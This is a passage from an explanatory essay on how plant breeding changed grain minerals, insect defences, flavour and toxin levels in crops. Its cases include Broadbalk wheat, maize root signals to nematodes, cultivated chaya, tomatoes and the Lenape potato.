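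*Reported crop yield gains from breeding may be overstated* (Moser, 2026) describes a criticism of this kind of trial, made in March 2026 by a group that included five University of Nebraska–Lincoln scientists. They argued that an old cultivar may do badly in a modern trial because pests and diseases have evolved to overcome its resistance, not because it always yielded less. Using data on 849 wheat cultivars at 17 locations, the group attributed only about half of the apparent gain in yield to higher yield potential, and the rest to the constant work of keeping wheat adapted to new conditions.

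The criticism concerns yield, but it could affect nutrients indirectly. A diseased plant may put less starch into its kernels, as the drought-stricken maize in Illinois did. Its minerals would then be more concentrated, making old cultivars look richer in minerals than they were in their own day. The Broadbalk archive can be used to check this because it holds grain from old cultivars harvested while they were still in common use. If disease had inflated the minerals in Squarehead's Master in 1988–1990, the gap in the side-by-side plots should have been wider than the gap in the archive, but the two were almost the same. The objection therefore does not seem to matter much, at least for that pair of wheats.

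### Losses without higher yield

Debnath, Dey and colleagues (2023), in *Historical shifting in grain mineral density of landmark rice and wheat cultivars*, ran a similar comparison in India. They chose 16 rice and 18 wheat cultivars released since the 1960s, each of which farmers had planted on at least 5 million hectares. They grew them all in pots of the same soil in West Bengal over two years.

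| Concentration (mg per kg) | 1960s cultivars | Newest cultivars |
|---|---|---|
| Zinc in polished rice | 19.9 | 13.4 |
| Iron in polished rice | 33.6 | 23.5 |
| Zinc in whole wheat | 24.3 | 17.6 |
| Iron in whole wheat | 57.6 | 46.4 |

The newest cultivars date from the 2000s for rice and the 2010s for wheat. Wheat yields rose by 19 per cent across the series. If the grain had contained the same total amount of zinc, the higher yield would have lowered the concentration by 16 per cent. The concentration fell by more than a quarter, so the newer wheats put less zinc into their grain in total. Rice yields did not rise significantly, so dilution cannot explain any of the loss in these pots.

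Debnath and colleagues think decades of breeding may have damaged the way cereals control which elements enter the grain. Their evidence is indirect: chemically similar elements that plants normally take up together, such as calcium and strontium, were only weakly correlated. Some of their other results need repeating. Arsenic in rice was 16 times as high in the newest cultivars as in the oldest, and sulphur in wheat had more than tripled, but each decade had only two to four cultivars, so one unusual plant could shift an average a long way.

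A larger study also suggests that higher yields explain only part of the decline. Devkota, Sileshi and colleagues (2026), in *Grain zinc, iron and protein concentrations of contemporary wheat cultivars fall short*, pooled 243 field studies from 41 countries. Yields rose in bread wheats released between 1960 and 2024, while concentrations of zinc, iron and protein fell. Among the studies that compared different wheats, 61.5 per cent found a significant negative correlation between yield and protein, but only 31.6 per cent found one between yield and zinc. The trend over time is less certain than one from a single trial because the pooled wheats grew in different soils and climates. Still, if high yield always diluted zinc, far more of the studies should have detected it.

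Wild emmer, an ancestor of modern wheat, has a gene that affects these nutrients by another route. The gene, *NAM-B1*, is also called *Gpc-B1*, for "grain protein content". According to *Agronomic biofortification in crops with Zn* (2026), it codes for a transcription factor that controls leaf ageing. As a leaf ages, it breaks down its proteins, and the plant moves the nitrogen to the seed, along with zinc and iron. The working version of the gene raises the levels of all three in the grain, but most modern wheat has a version that does not work.

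This is pleiotropy, as in the tomato colour mutation, and it may help explain why nutrients in wheat often rise and fall together. Devkota and colleagues found a significant positive correlation between zinc and iron in 73 per cent of studies that compared bread wheats. A breeder who selects for protein might therefore preserve some zinc and iron without measuring either. Murphy and colleagues raised this possibility when they found that zinc and iron, unlike the other minerals they tested, did not decline significantly with yield.

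It is less clear how wheat lost the working gene. The 2026 review describes it as an inadvertent loss from the domesticated gene pool. Leaves that stay green for longer can keep making sugar, so farmers who kept the plumpest grain may have favoured the broken version, but this is conjecture. If the loss goes back to early wheat, it cannot explain the drop in minerals at Broadbalk, where concentrations held steady for 120 years before the short-strawed cultivars arrived. Cultivated emmer has much more protein than bread wheat in Devkota and colleagues' data (median 23.1 per cent against 12.5), but the two differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to one gene.

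### Does it matter to people's diets?

Marles argues that the alarm over declining nutrients is largely misplaced. One of his reasons is that comparing editions of the food tables is "inherently a flawed approach". Chemists measured iron in plants by a colour reaction in the 1930s, by atomic absorption from the 1970s and by plasma spectrometry from the 1980s, and some British editions included parts of the plant that later ones left out. He also objects to work that relies on such comparisons, particularly a 2013 paper by Rosanoff that linked falling magnesium in food to deaths from heart disease. These objections are sound, and Davis had already made several of them.

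Minerals vary so much within a crop that the reported declines fall inside the normal range. In McGrath's winter wheat, iron and zinc differed threefold between samples. More recently, Adams and colleagues tested wheats across Oregon, Washington and Idaho. Sever reports that the soil's nutrient supply affected the grain more than the choice of variety did. Even so, the varieties that accumulated more zinc did so at every site.

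Marles accepts the Broadbalk results as a real decline connected with yield and harvest index. The disagreement is over whether a change within the natural range matters. But an average can fall a long way without leaving that range. Suppose zinc in wheat varies between 15 and 60 milligrams per kilogram, and the average drops from 35 to 26. Every sample could still lie within the old limits, yet people who eat wheat from many fields would get about a quarter less zinc from it. The side-by-side trials detect this kind of shift because they hold constant the soil and weather, which cause much of the variation.

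Whether a quarter less zinc in wheat does any harm depends on what else people eat. Fan and colleagues report that bread supplied 11 per cent of the zinc in British adults' diets around 2000. Reversing a 25 per cent fall would increase the zinc in bread by a third, but total zinc intake by less than 4 per cent. Milling has a greater effect. Adams found that refining removes up to 90 per cent of some nutrients. So Marles is probably right about Britons with varied diets.

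India is different because rice and wheat together provide more than half of people's energy. Debnath and colleagues estimate that wheat from 1960s cultivars met 56.9 per cent of an adult's recommended zinc, and that wheat from 2010s cultivars meets 25.5 per cent. Much of that drop is because Indians now eat less wheat. The lower concentration alone would have reduced the share to about 41 per cent, which is still a serious loss in a country where many people are short of zinc. Fan and colleagues add that grain contains phytate, which hinders the absorption of zinc and iron. At Broadbalk the ratio of both minerals to phytate has fallen, so people may absorb a smaller share of what remains.

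### Which crops and which nutrients

The evidence of decline is strongest for zinc in wheat. Zinc concentrations fell at Broadbalk, at both Kansas sites, in Mexico, in the north-western United States and in wheat grown in pots in India, and breeders are now trying to restore them. Magnesium and copper also fell at Broadbalk, but copper showed no trend in Kansas. Iron usually declined, but not in Italian durum wheat, and at only one of the two Kansas sites. The evidence for calcium is weaker still, and selenium concentrations depend mostly on the soil and on sulphur.

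The protein content of cereals has tended to fall as yields rose. *Long-term trends in grain yield and main nutrient contents* (2026) found this in Chinese rice, wheat and maize between 1980 and 2024, and cites the same pattern in American wheats released from 1870 to 2013. Hard red spring wheat is an exception. Its yield has risen for six decades on the northern Great Plains while its protein has stayed high, according to a 2026 report from Science Societies, the joint site of the American agronomy, crop and soil science associations. Bakers buy this wheat for its protein, so breeders had a commercial reason to measure it. The correlation between yield and protein made it harder to raise yield without losing protein, but did not prevent it.

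The evidence for rice depends heavily on the Indian pot trial, and a field trial with more cultivars per decade would show whether its results hold. Maize has lost a modest share of its protein and oil. Fruit and most vegetables get the most alarming headlines but have the least evidence of losses. In 2009 Davis knew of no trial that compared old and new cultivars of any fruit, and broccoli was the only vegetable on his list.

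## Crops that lost their defences against insects

Breeding can change the substances and structures that protect a plant from insects. The idea that such changes made crops easier for insects to eat is called the reduced-defence hypothesis. The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers measure two different things, resistance and defence traits. Resistance refers to how much of the plant insects eat and how well they survive and grow on it. A defence trait is a feature that may cause resistance, such as a toxin, a tough leaf or a coat of hairs, so a plant can lose one of these traits and still be hard for insects to eat.

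### Three explanations and what they predict

People may have deliberately bred out defences that made plants taste bitter or gave them stinging hairs. If so, the losses should be largest in the parts people eat or handle, whether or not yield rose.

Crops may instead have lost their defences because defence and growth compete for resources. Plants build toxins and tough tissue from carbon and nitrogen that they could otherwise use to grow. If this is the cause, plants with larger fruit or more grain should be less well defended, even among wild plants that nobody bred for flavour. Chapuis, Leménager and colleagues (2023) explain in *Domestication provides durum wheat with protection from locust herbivory* that, in theory, crops should lose leaf toughness and hairs first, because a plant cannot recycle the material in them.

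The third possible explanation is relaxed selection. Random mutations damage genes more often than they improve them, so in fields protected from insects, defences should gradually decay in any part of the plant, including parts that nobody eats. The losses should also be patchy, because chance largely determines which genes break first.

These explanations can work together. If a defence takes resources away from growth, a plant without it will yield more in a protected field, and a breeder who keeps the highest-yielding plants will speed up the loss. But relaxed selection requires that crops face less pressure from insects than wild plants do, which is doubtful for most of the history of farming. Chen, Gols and Benrey (2015), in *Crop Domestication and Its Impact on Naturally Selected Trophic Interactions*, note that plant-eating insects are generally more abundant in farmland than in natural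 vegetation. Before farmers had effective insecticides, a poorly defended plant may have suffered more in a field than in the wild.

### Broad comparisons of crops and wild plants

The largest body of evidence comes from *Domestication impacts on plant-herbivore interactions* (Whitehead, Turcotte and Poveda, 2017), a meta-analysis that pooled 2,098 comparisons between crops and their wild relatives from 89 studies covering 73 crops. After adjusting for the tendency of closely related species to resemble one another, the meta-analysis found that domestication had consistently reduced resistance to insects, although the size of the effect depended on the part of the plant and on how researchers had measured resistance.

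However, defence traits such as toxins and physical barriers had decreased in some crops and increased in others. They decreased consistently only in reproductive organs, such as fruits and seeds, or in the part people harvest. This is some evidence against relaxed selection as the main cause, because relaxed selection doesn't explain why roots and leaves would keep their defences while fruits lose them.

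Resistance may have fallen without a measured fall in defences because researchers measured the wrong traits, since they usually test the compounds they already suspect. Insects may also respond to the mixture of compounds rather than to the amount of any one. Chapuis and colleagues cite a separate meta-analysis that found lower nutritional quality in 70 per cent of crops than in their wild ancestors, with an average difference of about 10 per cent. This counts against the explanation that insects thrive on crops, regardless of defences, because crops are more nutritious. Insects on poor food may eat more to make up for it, which would increase the damage to a crop even if its defences were intact, but this would not explain why insects also survive better on some crops.

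Some of the pooled studies did not test the effect of domestication well. Solís-Montero, Martínez-Natarén and colleagues (2020), in *Herbivory and anti-herbivore defences in wild and cultivated Cnidoscolus aconitifolius*, point out that researchers sometimes compared crops in gardens or fields with wild plants in quite different surroundings. Water, nutrients and neighbouring plants all affect defences. Chen and colleagues describe work in which crops and their ancestors, grown together on poor soil in a natural habitat, looked more alike and suffered similar rates of attack.

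The measured loss of resistance also depends on which wild plant the crop is compared with. Chen and colleagues report that the share of insect-resistant plants in wild populations ranges from 1 to 45 per cent. If early farmers took their seed from a population in which only 1 per cent of plants were resistant, their crop may never have had much resistance to lose. Comparing that crop with an unusually resistant wild plant would then greatly overstate the loss.

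Testing many crops with the same insects and methods avoids some of these problems. Turcotte, Turley and Johnson (2014) did this for 29 crops and their close wild relatives in *The impact of domestication on resistance to two generalist herbivores*, using a sap-sucking aphid and a moth whose caterpillars chew the plant. Turcotte, Lochab and colleagues (2015) report in *The ecological and evolutionary ramifications of evolutionary change during plant domestication* that domestication did not consistently reduce resistance to either pest. The 29 pairs also did not show the trade-off between growth and defence that the resource explanation predicts.

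Turcotte is also an author of the meta-analysis, and the two results conflict less than they appear to. Aphids and most caterpillars feed on leaves and stems, whereas the meta-analysis found the strongest losses in fruits. An average over 73 crops can also fall even if many of them have not changed. The selection of crops studied may be somewhat biased, since entomologists have more reason to investigate a crop that already has a pest problem.

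The 2015 research also measured how aphids evolved on a subset of the plants. Aphid populations evolved 13.5 per cent more slowly on crops than on wild relatives and kept 10.4 per cent more genotypic diversity. Domestication can therefore affect how pests evolve even where a crop is no harder to eat than its ancestor.

### Bitter leaves and stinging hairs

Chaya, a shrub from Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula, is a good example of a crop whose defences were removed deliberately. People there boil its leaves for food and still grow it in home gardens near its wild relatives. Wild chaya has stinging hairs, and people prefer large, soft leaves with few hairs. Solís-Montero and colleagues compared wild and cultivated plants in their usual habitats and in a shared garden, without pesticides or fertiliser in either place.

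| Average per leaf | Wild chaya | Cultivated chaya |
|---|---|---|
| Area eaten | 2.9% | 5.5% |
| Force needed to pierce the leaf (newtons per mm²) | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Hairs along the edge | 1,423 | 557 |
| Hairs on the main rib | 20.6 | 0.7 |

The cultivated plants also had about three times as many plant-eating insects as the wild ones, and insects ate nearly twice as much of their leaves. The gap in leaf damage did not differ significantly between the shared garden and the plants' usual habitats, so the surroundings cannot explain it. Some of the difference in hairs, however, depended on where the plants grew. Cultivated chaya had more hairs along the leaf edge in the shared garden than in home gardens, while wild chaya had fewer there than in the forest.

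The resource explanation does not fit chaya well. People say they prefer bigger leaves, but cultivated leaves are smaller than wild ones, at about 124 square centimetres against 152, so the plant did not give up its hairs to grow a larger leaf. Both kinds of leaf also contain about the same amount of tannin, a bitter defensive substance. Cultivated leaves are less tough and less hairy, and people can feel both differences with their fingers. A preference for soft, smooth leaves might explain those changes, but it does not obviously explain why domestication also weakened the plant's protection by ants, which visit nectar glands at the base of the leaves and defend chaya from insects.

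Cabbage gives a similar result for chemical defences. Its sharp taste comes from glucosinolates, compounds that also protect it from insects. In an experiment with 360 plants, two cultivated forms had lower levels than wild cabbage. Growers had bred both forms for large leaves. If leaf growth had taken resources away from defence, plants with larger leaves should have had less glucosinolate. But one class of glucosinolates had no significant relationship with leaf area, and the other increased slightly with it. The researchers concluded that people had probably selected against the compounds themselves.

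The cabbage experiment also tested how the plants respond to attack. Many plants keep their defences low until an insect starts feeding, which saves resources. In the wild cabbages, both classes of glucosinolates rose after caterpillars had fed on the plants. In the cultivated forms, one class rose less and the other fell below the level in undamaged plants. Someone who tasted only undamaged leaves could not have selected directly against this response.

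Glucosinolates had fallen about as much in the stems as in the leaves, although the growers had bred these forms for their leaves. This could be pleiotropy, if the same genes control the compounds throughout the plant. Relaxed selection would also produce this pattern, so the experiment does not rule it out.

Cultivars of the same crop can differ greatly in their resistance to insects. *Does Domestication Affect Structural and Functional Leaf Epidermal Traits?* (2022) describes an experiment in which fall armyworm caterpillars ate leaves from wild and cultivated Mexican chili peppers. Most caterpillars died on the wild plants. Fewer died on four of the cultivars, but two others were about as deadly as the wild peppers. A study of only one cultivar could have found either a clear loss of resistance or none.

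### Larger apples with weaker chemistry

Apples allow a more direct test of the resource explanation because they vary so much in size. In *Resource allocation trade-offs and the loss of chemical defences during apple domestication*, Whitehead and Poveda examined 52 wild and 56 domesticated genotypes whose fruit varied more than 26-fold in size. All the trees grew in one collection in Geneva, New York, under the same management. The researchers measured 96 phenolics, a large family of compounds that includes many bitter and astringent ones, in the skin, flesh and seeds.

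Domesticated apples had lower concentrations of phenolics, and a less diverse mixture, in all three parts. Larger apples also had lower concentrations in the flesh, even among wild apples, where people's taste could not have caused the difference. The relationship with size generally also held within cider apples and within eating apples. Cider apples had more phenolics on average than eating apples, as one would expect if people bred the compounds out mainly from fruit they meant to eat fresh or cook.

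The researchers then compared three statistical models of how domestication lowered phenolics. In the first, it did so directly, for example because people preferred milder fruit. In the second, it did so only by making apples larger. The third combined both effects and fitted much better than the other two. Its score on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises unnecessary complexity, was 21 points better than the size-only model's and 24 points better than the direct-only model's. A gap of 10 is usually considered strong evidence.

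The result tentatively supports competition for resources between growth and defence as one cause among others. The researchers analysed one fruit per tree, so they could not fully separate inherited differences from differences in growing conditions. They also measured concentrations of defensive compounds, which can fall through dilution even if the tree makes just as much of them. An insect that eats a fixed amount of flesh gets a smaller dose either way, but only a fall in the total amount would show that the tree had diverted resources from defence to growth.

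Weaker chemical defences did not make domesticated apples more vulnerable to their most important pest, the codling moth. Whitehead and Poveda put a newly hatched larva on each of 14 to 19 fruits per tree, recorded which larvae survived and weighed the pupae. They also gave mated moths a branch to lay eggs on. In direct comparisons, survival, pupal weight and egg laying did not differ between wild and domesticated apples. When the researchers accounted for chemistry and fruit size, the moths did slightly better on wild apples.

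Female codling moth pupae were lighter when the apple flesh contained a more diverse mixture of phenolics, but a higher total concentration gave no extra protection. Codling moths feed mainly on apples and have probably adapted to most of their compounds, so a less specialised insect might have responded differently. In apples, defence traits fell but resistance to the codling moth did not, which is the reverse of the overall pattern in the meta-analysis.

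### Wheat that became harder to eat

Durum wheat changed in the opposite direction. Chapuis and colleagues compared ten modern durum cultivars with ten samples of wild emmer, its ancestor. They grew the plants in unfertilised soil and enclosed them in cages in a field in southern France. Each cage used to test feeding held 30 young migratory locusts. In a laboratory test, they gave individual locusts a choice between leaf discs from a durum cultivar and a wild emmer sample, covering all 100 possible pairs.

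The locusts preferred the wild wheat to durum. Durum leaves were tougher, although theory had predicted that tough tissue would be among the first defences lost. They also contained more protein, so a lack of protein does not explain the preference. Both wheats had a poor balance of protein and digestible carbohydrate for locusts. Chapuis and colleagues suspect that durum contains nitrogen compounds that repel or poison grasshoppers, but they did not identify any.

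People do not harvest wheat leaves for food, so there is no reason to expect that breeders deliberately removed the leaves' defences. Competition for resources is a reason to expect weaker leaves, because modern durum puts far more into its grain. Relaxed selection is another, because the cultivars in the experiment date from the 1970s to the 1990s, after short-strawed wheat and modern insecticides arrived. Neither competition nor relaxed selection can explain why the leaves became tougher.

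Results for aphids on another wheat were less clear. In *Effects of a Wild Wheat Genotype on Aphid-Parasitoid Interactions*, Coll, Elron and Wajnberg (2026) put six adult aphids on each plant of one wild emmer genotype and one bread wheat cultivar. Three days later, each wild plant had about 72 aphids and each cultivated plant had about 56. By the end of the experiment, the cultivated plants had more aphids, but they had also grown much larger, and the number of aphids per gram of plant did not differ significantly between the two.

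Coll and colleagues also released tiny wasps that lay their eggs inside aphids. About 2.7 times as many young wasps emerged from aphids on the cultivated wheat. So a crop can become a better place for a pest's enemies as well as for the pest. The experiment used only one genotype of each wheat, so it cannot show whether wheat domestication generally had this effect. But it does show why counting pests on caged plants can mislead when the pests' enemies are left out.

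### The maize root signal

Some plants defend themselves by attracting the enemies of whatever is eating them, which entomologists call indirect defence. Many maize varieties do this against the western corn rootworm, a beetle whose larvae eat maize roots. Farmers in the United States have used more pesticide on maize against this insect than against any other. When the larvae feed, the roots release (E)-β-caryophyllene, a volatile compound that attracts nematodes. Some of these microscopic worms infect and kill insect larvae.

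Rasmann, Köllner and colleagues discovered the signal with a glass chamber full of moist sand, connected by six arms to six pots (*Recruitment of entomopathogenic nematodes by insect-damaged maize roots*, 2005). They released about 2,000 nematodes in the middle and a day later counted how many had entered each arm. More nematodes moved towards plants with rootworm larvae than towards undamaged plants or plants whose roots the researchers had stabbed with a metal tool. The researchers found caryophyllene in roots that larvae had fed on but none in healthy roots. When they injected the pure compound into a pot of sand, almost three times as many nematodes entered the arm leading to that pot as entered the average untreated arm.

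The compound suits this purpose because it moves quickly through sand. A detector 10 centimetres away picked it up within half an hour.

Of three commercial maize varieties that the team tested, Graf and Delprim released the signal, caryophyllene, when larvae attacked their roots, but Pactol did not. Nematodes moved towards the first two but not towards Pactol. When the researchers added caryophyllene to the sand around Pactol, the variety attracted as many nematodes as the others, so the missing compound was enough to explain the difference.

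The researchers then tested Graf and Pactol in a field in Hungary, where the rootworm had recently become established. They planted the two varieties alternately in small circles, put six larvae on each plant and released about 10,000 nematodes in the centre of each circle three times. Nematodes infected 43.6 per cent of the larvae recovered from Graf roots and 8.3 per cent of those from Pactol. Fewer adult beetles emerged near Graf than near Pactol.

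Graf and Pactol differ in other ways, so the researchers did a second field experiment with Pactol alone. They injected caryophyllene into the soil beside half the plants, and fewer than half as many adult beetles emerged there as beside the untreated plants. Nematode infection rates did not differ between the two groups, perhaps because poor irrigation left too few larvae to examine. The researchers therefore tested in the laboratory whether the compound harmed the larvae directly. Without nematodes, just as many beetles emerged from treated pots as from untreated ones.

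### How North American maize lost the signal

Most North American maize lines release little or no caryophyllene, but European lines and teosinte, the wild ancestor of maize, do release it. Maize therefore kept this signal through domestication, and one branch of the crop lost it later. Rasmann and colleagues knew of no earlier example of a crop losing a signal of this kind.

In 2008 Köllner and colleagues traced the loss to *tps23*, the gene for the enzyme that makes caryophyllene. North American varieties still have the gene, but it is barely active. Chen and colleagues write that artificial selection probably altered a regulatory region, a stretch of DNA that controls when a gene is active. The tomato colour mutation, by contrast, damaged the protein itself, and in Texas cytoplasm a gene that seed companies wanted exposed maize to a fungus.

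*A maize landrace that emits defense volatiles in response to herbivore eggs* (2017) reported that a South American landrace, a traditional variety that local farmers have maintained, greatly increased the activity of *tps23* in response to moth eggs and to a treatment that imitates insect feeding, while the North American line B73 did not. The landrace's version of the enzyme also differs in its amino acids, so variation among maize lines may not come from regulation alone.

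The North American loss may be less complete than it first appeared. *Integration of Plant Defense Traits with Biological Control of Arthropod Pests* (2016) describes the signal as unintentionally bred out of commercial North American hybrids. But *Herbivory Protection via Volatile Organic Compounds Is Influenced by Maize Genotype* (2022) cites an experiment in which B73 and another American line, B104, produced more caryophyllene after fall armyworm caterpillars fed on them. Real caterpillars may trigger a response that the imitation treatment does not. The armyworm eats mainly leaves, so this result does not show that these lines' roots can attract nematodes.

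Maize may have lost a second signal. When a stemborer moth lays eggs on certain landraces, the plants release compounds that attract parasitic wasps before any caterpillar hatches. According to *Genome wide association analysis of a stemborer egg induced "call-for-help" defence trait* (2020), the improved hybrids that researchers first tested did not do this, but they had tested only a few hybrids and later extended the work to 146 kinds of maize.

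Breeders had no reason to notice either loss. A yield trial would show the damage from rootworms but not that some varieties attracted fewer nematodes. Insecticides would have hidden the difference further, and even an untreated trial could have missed it if the soil held few suitable nematodes. Rasmann and colleagues speculate that the missing signal helps explain why earlier attempts to control rootworms with nematodes in North America had mixed results.

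### Restoring the signal, and what it costs

If the missing compound was responsible, putting it back should restore the protection. Degenhardt, Hiltpold and colleagues (2009), in *Restoring a maize root signal that attracts insect-killing nematodes*, inserted a gene from oregano into a maize line that did not release caryophyllene. They planted the modified and unmodified maize in field plots with rootworms, then released nematodes. The modified plants had significantly less root damage, and 60 per cent fewer adult beetles emerged around them. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of Graf with Pactol, because the plants differed by an inserted gene rather than by their whole breeding history.

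The oregano gene was active all the time, whereas the natural signal starts when an insect attacks. Robert, Erb and colleagues (2013), in *Genetically engineered maize plants reveal distinct costs and benefits*, studied maize that constantly released caryophyllene and a related compound. Fewer adults of another rootworm species emerged near these plants, but in the conditions of the field trial, the overall disadvantages of constant release outweighed the benefits.

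Releasing volatile signals also seems to harm ordinary maize. In a comparison of six inbred lines, the ones that released the most volatiles after an attack also had the largest reduction in performance. Competition for resources is therefore a plausible cause of the signal's loss. A line with an inactive *tps23* might have yielded slightly more in a field where insecticides, rather than nematodes, controlled the rootworms. But the great harm caused by constant production is weak evidence of how much a maize plant would gain by losing a signal that it uses only when attacked.

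Breeders are very unlikely to have removed the trait deliberately, since nobody eats maize roots and nobody was measuring what they released. Relaxed selection could have allowed the inactive version to spread, particularly if nematodes had little effect on rootworms in American fields. It could also have spread by chance, if the few plants that founded important breeding lines happened to carry it. The experiments show how the loss affected the plants, but not which of these processes caused it.

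### Weaker partnerships with soil bacteria

Soybeans and other legumes also depend on bacteria in their roots called rhizobia, which turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use and get sugar in return. Some strains supply much less nitrogen than others, and a plant does better if it can give those strains less sugar. In 2007 Kiers and colleagues tested six soybean cultivars from 60 years of breeding with a mixture of good and poor strains. Newer cultivars produced less seed than older ones under these conditions and fell further short of what they could achieve with good bacteria, according to *Impact of plant domestication on rhizosphere microbiome assembly and functions* (2015). Relaxed selection is a natural explanation, because a plant in soil that is already rich in nitrogen loses little by housing poor strains. *The Impacts of Domestication and Breeding on Nitrogen Fixation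 Symbiosis in Legumes* (2020) proposes this, but also suggests a trade-off with traits that breeders wanted, such as disease resistance. Six cultivars are too few to show which explanation is right, or to conclude that soybeans in general have declined.

### Which explanation fits best

Deliberate removal is the best-supported explanation, at least for the parts of a plant that people eat or handle. It explains the softer, less hairy leaves of cultivated chaya and the milder taste of cabbage better than competition for resources does. It also fits the consistent fall in defence traits in the harvested organs of many crops, although that pattern is not decisive on its own because those organs have usually grown larger too. In apples, where researchers could separate taste from size to some extent, both seem to have contributed.

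Competition for resources therefore explains the loss of defences in some crops, but not as a general rule. Turcotte's 29 pairs showed no such trade-off, and durum wheat developed tougher leaves while also yielding more grain. A breeder who selects for yield cannot assume that defences will either fall or stay the same.

Relaxed selection is the least tested of the three explanations. Other mechanisms can also weaken defences in parts of a plant that people don't eat, such as the coat of a sunflower seed. In wild sunflowers, the seed coat has a hard, black layer that protects the seed from insects. Chen and colleagues report that this layer maps to the same region of the genome as branching, so selection for plants with fewer branches seems to have weakened the seeds' protection. The cause could be linkage or pleiotropy, either of which can weaken a defence even in fields where insects are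 present.

A better test would be to grow cultivars from before and after the arrival of modern insecticides side by side and measure defences in the parts people do not eat. If relaxed selection matters, those defences should decline faster in the later cultivars, even among plants with similar yields. Researchers have already grown 45 maize cultivars from 1920 to 2001 together to measure protein and oil, and these cover the right period. Measuring what their roots release when rootworms attack could also narrow down when American maize lost its signal.

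## Why breeders did not notice, and what made them look

A maize breeder who never measured what roots release could not have noticed that the roots of American maize had stopped releasing their signal to nematodes. What breeders measure depends largely on what official trials require and what their customers pay for.

### What trials measure and who pays for it

In Canada, a new cultivar of a major field crop must do well in government-run trials before anyone can sell it, according to the National Research Council's *Safety of Genetically Engineered Foods* (2004). The trials compare it with standard commercial cultivars at several sites over several years. Plant pathologists test its resistance to the relevant diseases, and cereal chemists analyse the grain. A committee from industry, government and universities then decides whether it is good enough to register. In the United States, regulators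 do not check conventionally bred cultivars for health or environmental safety before release, and breeders largely monitor themselves.

Even a thorough trial covers only the traits on its list, and the same is true of the tests that developers run on AI models before release. Buyers strongly influence which traits are on the list. For example, Penn State's *Pennsylvania Potato Research Report* (2020) includes tables on how well potatoes work for crisps and French fries, as well as trials of blight resistance.

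Klee and Tieman, in *Genetic challenges of flavor improvement in tomato*, explain that breeders of fresh tomatoes sell to growers rather than to the people who eat the fruit, and that growers mostly earn money by weight, with nothing extra for taste. Breeders therefore concentrate on yield, disease resistance, size and appearance. Stamp, in *Restoring Tomato Flavor*, writes that the best seed merchants of the late 1800s also selected for taste, when growers often sold directly to the public. After the Second World War, growers sold instead to distributors, who needed fruit that would keep.

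A breeder who wanted to select for flavour would struggle to measure it. Klee and Tieman gave the same cultivars to tasting panels in different seasons. St Pierre, an heirloom tomato, scored 25.3 for overall liking in March 2010 and 10.2 in May 2012. Scores for about 100 varieties across all seasons ranged from 2 to 33, so St Pierre's score shifted by nearly half the range without any change in its genes. Chemical analysis costs more than tasting panels, and its results also vary with the season.

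### Small losses that add up

Harry Klee compares the tomato's decline to an orchestra that loses one instrument a year (Griffin, 2017, *In quest to grow a better tomato, breeders forgot about taste*). Listeners would hardly miss a single clarinet, he says, but after fifty years a newcomer would immediately hear that something was wrong.

Suppose each year's new cultivar has 1 per cent less of some flavour compound than the one it replaces. After fifty years, about 60 per cent (0.99^50) is left. Yet each cultivar differs from its predecessor by only 1 per cent, which a change in the weather could easily hide. Trials that compare each candidate with current commercial cultivars have this weakness, because the standard declines along with the candidates. Keeping one old cultivar in every trial would reveal the total loss.

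The flavour study that Klee joined compared modern and older tomatoes in this way. David Francis, a tomato breeder at Ohio State University, told Griffin that it did not adequately account for fruit size. He would compare modern cherry tomatoes with heirloom cherry tomatoes, and large modern fruit with large heirlooms. He also said that some heirlooms are insipid, and that Florida tomatoes often taste poor in Ohio because growers pick them green. Klee and Tieman agree that early picking and later handling probably cause much of the public's dissatisfaction. Klee's newcomer would therefore be right that the tomato had changed, but could easily blame breeding for too much of the change.

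### The Lenape potato

An unmeasured trait can also become more harmful. In 1967 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) released a potato called Lenape for making crisps. Koerth-Baker (2013) explains in *The case of the poison potato* that crisp makers want starchy potatoes because sugary ones burn on the outside before they cook through. Lenape suited them well. Akeley, Mills and Cunningham (1968) announced it in *Lenape*, whose full title advertised its high solids and "chipping quality". The Wise Potato Chip Company had helped to test it, according to Doyle's *Potential Food Safety Problems Related to New Uses of Biotechnology*.

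Lenape also contained a lot of glycoalkaloids, bitter and toxic compounds that help protect potatoes from insects and fungi. Two Canadians discovered this by accident in 1969. An Ontario potato breeder felt sick after eating Lenapes as new potatoes, tried them again and felt sick again, then sent a sample to Ambrose Zitnak, a biochemist at the University of Guelph. Canada had added Lenape to its official list of cultivars on 10 April of that year, according to the Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Registered Variety* page.

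Sinden, Sanford and Webb, in *Genetic and Environmental Control of Potato Glycoalkaloids*, collected the measurements that followed.

| Potatoes | Glycoalkaloids (mg per 100 g, fresh) |
|---|---|
| Normal range | 1–15 |
| Red Pontiac, average of 39 US sites | 4.3 |
| Kennebec, average of 39 US sites | 9.7 |
| Generally accepted safe limit | 20 |
| Lenape, average of 10 Canadian sites | 27 |
| Lenape, average of 39 US sites | 29 |
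| Lenape, worst US site | 65 |

Doctors and researchers have attributed illnesses, and a few deaths, to potatoes with more than 28 milligrams per 100 grams, so an average American Lenape was in the dangerous range. Growing conditions raised the levels in some crops, but they do not explain the difference between cultivars, because Kennebec reached 16 milligrams at the site where Lenape reached 65.

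USDA and the Pennsylvania experiment station withdrew Lenape in February 1970, after some resistance, according to Doyle. Their statement put its glycoalkaloids at about twice the level in commercial potatoes. The 39-site survey found larger differences, with Lenape containing three times as much as Kennebec and nearly seven times as much as Red Pontiac. The statement also warned people not to boil or bake Lenapes, since eating them whole might make them ill.

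That warning may explain why tests on crisps had not exposed the problem. The peel usually holds more than half of a potato's glycoalkaloids but makes up less than a fifth of its weight. Small, immature potatoes also tend to have higher concentrations than large, mature ones. Eating new potatoes in their skins would therefore give someone a much larger dose than eating the same weight of peeled potato.

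### Where the toxin came from

One of Lenape's eight great-grandparents was a wild potato, *Solanum chacoense*, which breeders had used to improve yield, solids and chipping quality. Its tubers and leaves generally contain 5 to 100 times as much glycoalkaloid as those of the cultivated potato. Sinden and colleagues could not test the plant in Lenape's pedigree because nobody had kept it, but they had good indirect evidence that it was the source of Lenape's high glycoalkaloid levels. German breeders had crossed the same species into potatoes in the 1950s for resistance to the Colorado beetle, and many of the offspring exceeded 20 milligrams.

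According to Sinden and colleagues, Lenape's breeders wanted the wild potato for its processing quality. This fits the original announcement better than the National Research Council's account, in which breeders selected Lenape for resistance to pests or disease. Under the Council's account, the toxin would have been part of Lenape's appeal, since a plant with more glycoalkaloids may suffer less damage and look better to breeders.

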